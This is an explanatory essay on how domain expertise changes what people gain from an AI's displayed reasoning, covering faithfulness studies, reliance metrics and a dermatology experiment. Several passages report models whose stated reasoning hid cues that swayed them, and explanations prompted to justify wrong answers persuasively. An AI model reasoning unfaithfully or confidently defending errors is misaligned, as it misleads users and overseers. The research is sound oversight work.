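# How expertise changes what people gain from seeing an AI's reasoning

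## What is shown, who is judging, and what would count as a benefit

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language often show some reasoning along with the answer. This may be pages of working, a short summary, or a list of smaller questions with an answer to each. People read it to decide whether to believe the answer. They may be physicians, patients, or workers earning a few dollars on an online task platform. Researchers in medicine, human-computer interaction and AI safety have studied whether the reasoning helps all of these readers, and whether it helps them equally.

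Suppose someone asks a system for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the system wrongly answers π²/4 + 2. Its reasoning starts with the fact that x² cos x has the same value at x and at −x, so a standard symmetry argument removes the exponential and leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. Integration by parts turns that into π²/4 minus twice the integral of x sin x over the same range. The reasoning then gives the integral of x sin x as −1, which leads to π²/4 + 2.

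Every step holds except the −1, which should be 1, and the correct answer is π²/4 − 2. A mathematician would probably catch this, because x sin x is never negative on that range, so its integral can't be negative either. She may not even need the reasoning, because x² cos x lies below x², and the area under x² from 0 to π/2 is only about 1.3, while the proposed answer is about 4.5. A reader without calculus sees a named technique and a neat reduction, and would see nearly the same text if the answer were right. The problem comes from an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (an LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that writes text). Their AI solved it correctly, but their study materials mention the sign slip as a possible error.

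Seeing an AI's reasoning may help a layperson catch errors that a mathematician would catch, or it may make a wrong answer easier to believe. The difference matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided.

### The forms of displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning is any text or set of steps shown with an AI answer that describes how the system reached, or could have reached, that answer. Four forms appear repeatedly in the experiments.

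A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out as running prose before or with its answer. It can be hard to follow. In the raw chain for the integral above, the model states the symmetry rule, expresses doubt about it, derives it again and ends with remarks on formatting the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) studied how people diagnose errors in such chains. Participants complained that the chains were long and repetitive, and they had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself.

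A summarized trace is a shortened version of the chain. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like this instead of the raw text. In their own experiment, the researchers had a separate model condense each chain to under 250 words.

Palod and colleagues produced explanations after the fact by giving a second model the question and the first model's answer, and instructing it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. These explanations cannot be a record of how the first model worked. Yet participants called them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the raw reasoning chain.

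Decomposed reasoning splits a problem into subquestions or subtasks that a reader can check separately. For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model splits the question into two subquestions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and compares the dates.

Even a chain of thought that a model writes before answering may not be what produced the answer. Some experiments have found models that kept the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or planted mistakes in it. Others have found models that were swayed by cues in the question but never mentioned them in their reasoning.

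### Faithful reasoning and checkable reasoning

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) started from those findings in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the source of much of the hope that decomposition will help readers. Under the definition they adopt, stated reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single run of text. In the other, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, then combined the results. The fresh context is meant to prevent a misleading hint in the original question from affecting subquestions that do not contain it.

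| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

A model that changes its answer when its reasoning changes is presumably using the reasoning, so a high figure in the third column counts as faithful. A low figure in the last column also counts as faithful, because the reasoning never acknowledged the user's suggestion. Factored decomposition does best on both measures but loses about four points of accuracy. Decomposition in one context had mixed results and did worse than the plain chain on the suggestion test.

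Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that further progress would let people verify whether a model's behavior is correct and safe. But every measurement in the table is of the model, and nobody read the decomposed reasoning to look for mistakes.

Checkability is whether a particular reader can verify the text with the knowledge, time and sources they have. It differs from faithfulness, which is a relation between the text and the model that wrote it. The after-the-fact explanation of the integral is a clean derivation that a calculus student can verify line by line, although it doesn't record how the first model got there. A perfectly faithful chain of reasoning, on the other hand, could be opaque to everyone outside the field. A valid derivation, whatever its origin, is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. Faithfulness matters more when the worry is about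 the process, for instance that a model is hiding a bias.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested directly how well people can check reasoning. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes, showed them reasoning in six formats, and planted one error in some of the texts. Readers of a plain chain of thought identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of correct texts. With a format that solves a series of subproblems, they found the faulty step almost as often (90.5%) but raised false alarms on 20.8% of correct texts. Participants still voted the subproblem format best for critical evaluation. Each person judged each format on only one error-detection problem, so the gap in false alarms reflects a handful of responses, and the formats also differed in length and wording.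 This is too little evidence to conclude that decomposition hurts. The result does show that neither improved faithfulness nor readers' own preference can replace a test of how well readers detect errors.

### Four things that studies call expertise

Researchers who compare experts with novices may have any of four things in mind.

- **Credentials**: degrees, licences, job titles and years of practice.
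- **Measured skill**: how well a person does on the task itself, or on a test close to it.
- **Familiarity with AI**: how often a person uses such systems and how well they know the typical failures.
- **Self-rated competence**: how good a person believes they are.

Experience in a job and skill at a study's task tend to go together, but loosely enough that mistaking one for the other can change what the study means. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), the "experts" were experienced tutors and the "novices" were crowdworkers, people recruited and paid through an online platform, who had never tutored. With AI help, the novices were more accurate overall, though they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. The labels describe tutoring experience and do not establish who was better at the judgments in the experiment.

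The substitution is easier to miss when the "expert" label comes from a questionnaire. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people personal-finance decisions and AI advice, and called the top 30% on a short self-rating scale "experts". They state that the label is shorthand for perceived expertise. They also repeated the analysis using the accuracy of people's first answers instead of the self-rating, and the pattern they had found for "experts" did not appear for the more accurate people. Someone who skimmed the paper could easily mistake this finding about confidence for one about financial knowledge.

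Comparing physicians by seniority can confuse the effects of clinical experience with those of familiarity with AI, since a young physician may have less clinical experience than a senior colleague but far more practice with chatbots. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by recording years of medical experience, radiology-specific expertise and experience with medical AI as separate variables.

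Expertise here means domain expertise, which is tested or trained competence in the subject of the answer. Credentials are a reasonable proxy for it only when the task is close to the person's daily work.

### Moderation, and the right thing to compare with

If expertise changes what people gain from seeing an AI's reasoning, then it is a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Testing for a moderator requires at least two groups of people and two conditions. Wolczynski and colleagues provide a clear example, although they varied whether the AI sometimes withheld its advice, rather than anything about its reasoning. The figures are the share of later advice that people accepted.

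| Group | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

When the AI always advised, the self-rated experts accepted much less advice than the other group, but that difference alone is not moderation. Moderation is the difference between the two groups' changes in the last column, which is about 20 points (p = 0.016 in the main analysis). Weighted by group size, the changes almost cancel, so a study that reported only the average would have found no effect.

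An experiment that shows reasoning to everybody therefore cannot reveal whether expertise changes the effect of seeing it, however much its experts and novices differ. Finding a clear effect in one group and none in the other is not enough either, because the difference between the effects needs its own test. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on two designs of a diagnostic aid. They found no significant difference between the groups on any measure, and they acknowledge that the study was underpowered. In their abstract, they still say that only novices tended to over-rely on the less automated design.

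A test of displayed reasoning should compare an answer shown with its reasoning against an answer-only display, which gives the same answer without the reasoning. Many studies instead use people working without AI as the comparison group, which inflates the apparent effect because an answer from a competent system helps by itself. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues made both comparisons. Its 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, and those who saw a chain of thought scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

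Even the 7.2 points may overstate how much the reasoning helped the reader, because prompting the model to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. They were right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought and 75% without. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect, though this also excluded some of the cases where help could matter most. Isolating the effect of the reasoning requires an experiment that holds the answer fixed and varies only what is shown with it.

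Other studies measure different things. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* (2026), five radiologists diagnosed brain tumors before and after seeing a model's suggestions. This comparison measures the value of the suggestions. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares two styles of chain of thought, so it can show which is better but not whether either is better than showing the answer alone.

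Comparison with an answer-only baseline can also prevent us from blaming the reasoning for errors people would have made without it. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers about equally often whether they saw the raw chain (54.0%) or only the answer (54.2%). The raw chain raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the AI is correct, but their figures for the raw chain show an increase only when the AI was correct. With 25 people in each condition, neither interpretation is secure.

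People benefit from seeing an AI's reasoning if they accept more right answers, or reject more wrong ones, than they do when they see only the answer, and if this gain outweighs any loss on the other measure. Feeling better informed or having greater trust does not count. Such benefits may not be common. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing to the effect of the prediction alone. Explanations could still have large, opposite effects in different groups that average to zero, which is why expertise is worth examining.

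### Two rival hypotheses

According to the substitution hypothesis, displayed reasoning makes up for expertise that readers lack by giving them content they can check. Few people know offhand which of two bands formed first, but anyone can look up two dates. Someone who cannot solve an integral might still notice that a sum of positive quantities has come out as −1. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* did check steps, some against their own knowledge and some by searching the web. If the hypothesis is right, novices should gain most and the gap between them and specialists should shrink, because specialists could often judge the answer without the reasoning.

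The prerequisite hypothesis holds that checking a step takes much the same knowledge as solving the problem, so only people with expertise can use the reasoning. Everyone else responds to surface features, such as its length, technical vocabulary or appearance of method. Palod and colleagues suspect something similar, that readers recognize the language of problem-solving and infer that the answer must be sound. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of expert players in question-answering contests, cites earlier work in which domain experts sometimes showed a warranted skepticism that novices lacked. If the hypothesis is right, showing the reasoning should widen the gap between experts and novices, and splitting it into parts may only give novices more surface features to respond to. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Showing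 separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications made people follow the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. The parallel is loose because these assessments were separate verdicts rather than steps of an argument.

Each hypothesis could hold in different settings. Much probably depends on whether an outsider can check the decisive step and what they have at hand to check it with. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open passages of evidence next to the model's verdict. Explanations did not increase overreliance (accepting wrong advice), and participants often used the evidence to recognize when persuasive explanations were misleading.

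The two hypotheses predict different behavior from the same reader only when the AI is wrong, as with π²/4 + 2. When the AI is right, a novice will accept the answer whether they checked the steps or were merely impressed by them.

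## How to compare the reliance of experts and novices

In a hypothetical study, novices and experts answer the same two-option questions with and without help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Novices get 60% right alone and 78% when they can see the AI's answers. Experts get 75% right alone and 84% with the AI's answers. Novices gain 18 points and experts gain 9, so researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the AI was twice as useful to novices.

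That conclusion looks doubtful once we separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The novices followed the AI on 95% of the questions it got right and 90% of those it got wrong. For the experts, the figures were 90% and 40%. The table sorts 100 questions by whether the AI was right and whether the person's final answer matched the AI's.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
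|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80 questions)** | Correct reliance: novices 76, experts 72 | Underreliance: novices 4, experts 8 |
| **AI wrong (20 questions)** | Overreliance: novices 18, experts 8 | Correct rejection: novices 2, experts 12 |

The novices hardly ever rejected the AI's answer. They improved because the AI was more accurate than they were, and they would have scored slightly higher (80%) by copying it every time. The experts caught 12 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejected 8 right ones.

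Now suppose the AI is right only half the time and both groups follow it at the same rates as before. The novices score 52.5%, below the 60% they score alone. The experts score 75%, the same as they score alone. Researchers often choose how many wrong AI answers to include in an experiment, and this choice can determine which group appears to gain.

When an AI's advice gets worse, people may not become careful enough to keep up their performance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice they believed came from an AI. Partway through, they lowered the chance that the advice was correct in steps from 90% to 45%. Participants' performance dropped and recovered only when the advice did, so any adjustment they made was too small to prevent the drop. Experts and novices may also adjust by different amounts. In *Effects of prevalence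 and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study without AI, medical specialists and novices looked for a type of blood cell. When the cells became rarer, the threshold for reporting one shifted more among novices who received feedback than among specialists.

Real data also show that people can become more accurate without getting better at judging the AI's advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right on 75% of listings. People who saw its separate assessments and explanations were more accurate than people who saw only its overall verdict (66.9% against 61.8%). They followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The researchers point out that this is almost exactly what would happen if people simply agreed with the AI more often.

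### Why people should answer before they see the advice

An expert who follows 90% of right advice would have given most of those answers anyway. To find out what the advice changed, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer, see the advice, and answer again. They count only the questions where the first answer and the advice differ, and they calculate two rates:

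- **Relative AI reliance** = initially wrong answers that the person corrects when the AI is right ÷ all initially wrong answers where the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = initially right answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong ÷ all initially right answers where the AI is wrong.

Applying these measures to the example requires assuming that each group's unaided accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The novices start out wrong on 32 of the 80 questions the AI gets right and correct 28 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 87.5%. They start out right on 12 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong and keep only 2 of those answers, so their relative self-reliance is 16.7%. The experts correct 12 of 20 wrong answers (60%) and keep 12 of 15 right ones (80%).

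The first answers also show how often the AI's advice misled each group. The novices gave 18 wrong answers that matched the AI's, but they had made the same mistake on 8 of those questions before seeing its answer. On the other 10, they gave up a right answer. The experts gave 8 wrong answers that matched the AI's, of which 5 repeated their own earlier mistake and 3 replaced a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues use "overreliance" only for right answers that people gave up, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). This is narrower than the definition in the table, and labels vary even more widely elsewhere. A review of reliance measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists one scheme in which correcting a wrong answer after right advice is "correct AI reliance" and another in which it is "beneficial over-reliance".

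Each rate is hard to interpret without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Among those who saw advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so people mostly kept their first answers, switching to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong.

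The opposite mistake is to assume that a rise in relative AI reliance is an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case. But they also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Together, these results look more like deference than better judgment.

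Committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it, so the two-step procedure could itself alter the behavior it measures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a somewhat reassuring experiment on predicting rearrest. Some people answered before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it immediately, and the researchers who ran it found no clear difference in accuracy.

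A third step can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual reasoning puzzles and recorded their answers before any help, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. People became more confident after seeing the explanation, but their accuracy did not improve.

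### Separating discrimination from deference

It is hard to rank two groups when each does better on one of the two rates. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception, converts a pair of rates into one measure of discrimination and one of deference. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating right advice that a person follows as a hit and wrong advice that a person follows as a false alarm. The standard formulas are:

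- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. A sensitivity of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative bias means they lean toward accepting advice, and a positive bias means they lean toward rejecting it.

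For the novices in the example, sensitivity is 1.64 − 1.28, or about 0.36, and bias is −1.46. For the experts, sensitivity is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53, and bias is −0.51. The novices gained twice as many points of accuracy as the experts, even though they could barely tell good advice from bad.

However, these figures count every question, including those where the person already agreed with the AI. An expert who ignored the AI would still match 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, giving a sensitivity of 1.35. Most of the experts' 1.53 therefore reflects knowledge of the subject rather than skill at judging advice. Novices who ignored the AI would have a sensitivity of 0.51, higher than the 0.36 they had with its help.

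Berger and colleagues avoid this by calculating the two rates only from cases where the person and the AI disagree. The novices' sensitivity then falls to 0.18 and the experts' to 1.09. The experts' bias becomes positive (0.29) because they tend to keep their own answer in these cases.

The evidence that real experts are better at judging when to follow an AI is weaker than one might expect. Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks that included skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. In five of the datasets, the same people had worked with and without AI, so the researchers could divide them into high, middle and low performers. The researchers found no systematic differences in sensitivity or bias between high and low performers.

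This result challenges the assumption that skill at a task brings skill at judging advice about it. But the researchers formed the groups within each dataset, so they compared dermatologists with other dermatologists, and a comparison with laypeople might come out differently. Experience does improve unaided judgment. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, which involved medical images and no AI, reports a sensitivity of 1.45 for novices and 2.73 for the most experienced group, with no change in bias from experience. Resolving a disagreement with an AI may take a different skill, because people have already used their knowledge to reach a first answer and also need some idea of when that answer is likely to be wrong.

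### How much each kind of mistake costs

Guo and colleagues begin with a contradiction in how people usually talk about overreliance. The novices in the example score 78% and the AI alone scores 80%, which suggests they should have followed it more. But 18 of their 22 errors came from following the AI when it was wrong, so they also seem to have relied on it too much.

They separate how often people follow the AI from how well people choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, and compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers. The novices disagree with the AI on 44 questions and follow it on 38 of them, although it is right on only 32, so they overrely. The experts disagree with it on 35 questions and follow it on 15, although it is right on 20, so they underrely.

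| Right answers out of 100 | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the AI alone and the person alone | 80 | 80 |
| Actual result with advice | 78 | 84 |
| Following the AI equally often, but on the best-chosen questions | 86 | 90 |
| Following the AI whenever it is right and the person is wrong, and never otherwise | 92 | 95 |

The reliance loss is the gap between the last two rows, which is 6 points for novices and 5 for experts. The discrimination loss is the gap between the actual result and the row below it, which is 8 points for novices and 6 for experts. The groups are much closer on this measure than their sensitivities suggest, because it counts lost answers, and experts still lose many by rejecting correct advice. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between the first and last rows, so that studies with different room for improvement can be compared on the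 same scale.

The last row is an upper bound, since it assumes that the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right, which a novice may have no way of knowing. The discrimination loss therefore reflects both carelessness and lack of knowledge, and a better display might reduce one without reducing the other.

Guo and colleagues reinterpreted an earlier experiment by separating the two losses. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and AI advice. Explanations did not improve overall performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

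Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation gives no new information to a perfectly rational decision-maker, who could already get everything useful from the question and the two answers. If so, reasoning can help only by making up for a reader's limits, which presumably differ between experts and novices.

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations seemed to help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Compared with the answer alone, an explanation written by a language model raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. However, each condition had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.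 I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

### Ways a comparison can mislead

Experts who already score 95% can gain at most 5 points, however good the display is. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers to avoid this ceiling, so their study doesn't show how professionals would respond. Low accuracy is also a problem. In one of the hotel-review datasets, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Guo and colleagues considered this experiment poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together, because the people had so little to contribute.

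Sensitivity also can't be calculated directly for someone who follows every piece of right advice, because the hit rate is 100% and its z value is infinite. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, the researchers could not calculate sensitivity for individual participants for this reason. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses for a different task, adds half a response to the count and one to the number of trials. This correction can mislead when right and wrong advice are unequally common. Someone who follows the AI on all of 12 right and 4 wrong answers shows no discrimination, but the corrected rates of 96% and 90% give a sensitivity of 0.49, which is higher than the 0.36 of the novices in the example. Peters and Scharlau also added half a response to each count, but within a statistical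 model that reflects the greater uncertainty of the less frequent type of trial.

The choice of scale can also reverse a conclusion about which group benefits more. Suppose seeing the AI's reasoning raises novices' accuracy from 50% to 60% and experts' from 85% to 92%. Novices gain more in percentage points (10 against 7), but their odds of being right rise by a factor of 1.5, while the experts' odds roughly double. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that one group benefits more should hold on both scales or be stated with the scale it depends on. A finding that one group gains while the other loses holds on both scales, because accuracy and odds always rise or fall together.

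Sorting people by their unaided scores and then measuring improvement from those same scores makes low performers appear to gain more from AI than they did. Some people land in the bottom group through bad luck and would do better on another attempt even without AI. Sorting them by a separate test of skill avoids the problem.

Experts and novices also need to answer the same questions. When given explanations from a language model, participants in studies by Cohen and colleagues corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors on visual puzzles and 47.5% on law-school questions. The studies used different people and different AI models, but neither set out to compare levels of expertise. If one group had been novices and the other specialists, the 31-point gap could easily have been mistaken for an effect of expertise.

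When researchers compare how explanations affect reliance on right and wrong advice, they also need to test whether the two effects differ. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting influential words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). They argue that people cannot simply have been relying on the AI more, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. The lack of a significant fall doesn't rule this out, because a small observed fall in a noisy measure may be compatible with a larger true fall. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern and tested the difference. Explanations increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007) and of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3% (p = 0.515), but the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.404).

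Comparing experts with novices is harder still, because a study must estimate the effect of reasoning separately for each group with right advice and with wrong advice. The comparison tests whether reasoning widens the gap between following right advice and following wrong advice more for one group than for the other. If each of the four estimated effects has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the combined comparison has a standard error of 8. The groups would have to differ by about 16 points for the result to reach the usual threshold for significance.

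## Skin diagnosis: laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested skin diagnosis with 623 laypeople, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians. The experiment also included an answer-only display and separate results for right and wrong advice, so it has most of what a comparison of experts and novices needs. They concluded that laypeople tend to follow an AI's explanations whether it is right or wrong, while physicians resist its errors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as "Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people", but the figures here come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article from the lead author's department, repeats the main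 results for laypeople.

The laypeople decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Half showed melanomas, and the AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12. The physicians and students had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases, drawn from 34 possible conditions. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of these.

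Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest gave the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added either a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, three similar images with the same label, or an explanation in words. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and others saw the advice first. The accuracy changes below come from those who answered first, because only they gave an unaided answer.

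An image classifier made the predictions, so the display did not affect them, unlike in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Xu and colleagues gave the photograph and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and told it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points, listing only criteria it was certain of. They gave it the same instructions when the label was wrong. The explanations are therefore after-the-fact justifications, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident.

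### What laypeople gained and lost

Laypeople were right on 69.7% of the photographs without help and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

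The overall figures depend on how often the AI was right. With explanations, 10 right predictions and 2 wrong ones give (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points. Compared with prediction only, explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, explanations would do better than prediction only as long as the AI was right more than 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) of the time, or about 58%.

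However, an AI that was right only 58% of the time would make laypeople less accurate with either display. On the same assumption, showing explanations improves on having no AI only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, and showing the prediction alone does so only above about 63%. By these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to help, laypeople would be more accurate on average with explanations than with the prediction alone.

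That advantage is uncertain, because the 2.9-point difference between showing explanations and showing only the prediction was not significant (p = 0.102). The average also counts every mistake equally, although a patient would probably care much more about a missed melanoma than about an unnecessary appointment. Across all displays, the AI raised accuracy on ordinary moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5. It mostly stopped people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer and did little to help them find cancers.

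The evidence that explanations increased deference is firmer. Because there were only two possible answers, a gain in accuracy when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong both mean that people moved toward the AI's answer. The two sum to 34.5 points with explanations and 23.2 with the prediction only, a significant difference (p = 0.032). The differences were not significant for right advice (p = 0.183) or wrong advice (p = 0.108) separately.

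In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, as saying that a wrong prediction hurts people more than a right one helps. That is true per photograph, but laypeople started out right about 70% of the time, so they had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. Assuming they found the photographs equally hard whether the AI was right or wrong, those who saw explanations corrected about 44% of their mistakes when it was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. Those who saw only the prediction corrected about 28% of their mistakes and gave up about 21% of their right answers.

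By these estimates, people had some ability to tell good advice from bad with either display. Explanations raised both rates by roughly half, as we would expect if they made the AI more persuasive without making its errors much easier to spot. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with explanations than with the other displays (p < 0.001).

### Are vague explanations more convincing?

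Zewe also reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but the preprint supports a narrower claim. Three dermatologists rated each heat map, set of similar images and written explanation for correctness and informativeness on five-point scales. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as low quality if its average was below 3 on either scale, so the category includes inaccurate explanations as well as vague ones.

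When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 11 to 12 points more than heat maps did, and by about 9 points more than similar images did. When the explanations were high quality, written ones had no significant advantage. Poor written explanations were therefore more persuasive than poor heat maps, but these results don't show whether vague text is more persuasive than precise text.

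The coefficients in the preprint's supplement imply that, when the AI was right, accuracy rose 9.6 points more with poor written explanations than with good ones. When the AI was wrong, the difference was only about 1 point. The preprint gives no significance test for either difference. The researchers also did not randomly assign good and poor explanations to the same photographs. GPT-4V may have tended to write poor explanations for photographs on which laypeople had more to gain from the prediction itself.

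When the AI was wrong, the only significant difference in this analysis was that laypeople were about 12 points less accurate with explanations the dermatologists had rated highly than with highly rated heat maps (p = 0.033).

One of the study's examples suggests how an accurate observation can mislead. The AI labeled an atypical but benign mole as melanoma, and its explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and the study's tutorial had taught participants to look for it. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely mentioned features that were absent, but they often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. A layperson could look at the mole, confirm that it was uneven, and feel they had verified the explanation. But judging whether that much unevenness points to cancer takes experience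 that a short tutorial cannot provide. This is a problem for the substitution hypothesis, because a reader may be able to check every observation in an explanation and still be unable to judge its conclusion.

### Which display helped physicians most

The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows the gains by display, adjusted for differences between participants.

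| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians did worst with explanations in words on both measures. They did best with the prediction alone on the first diagnosis, but heat maps beat it when the whole list counted. Zewe's statement that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone is therefore true only for the first diagnosis. Even on that measure, the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and explanations was not significant. The p-value is 0.268 in the preprint's text and 0.205 in its supplement, and the confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with explanations to 4 points better. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians on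 average, so the estimates are imprecise.

Compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, laypeople did 2.9 points better with explanations and physicians did 8.1 points worse. This 11-point difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10, calculated from the standard errors in the supplement). Even if it were, it would be hard to attribute to expertise, because the groups did different tasks. Xu and colleagues caution that the two studies are not directly comparable.

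Explanations seemed to improve physicians' calibration, the match between how confident they were and how often they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence still matched their accuracy better with explanations, whereas the other displays weakened the match. This could benefit patients, since a doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer them to a specialist. But the reported p-value for the 0.49 correlation implies only about 26 data points, so a few physicians could have strongly influenced it.

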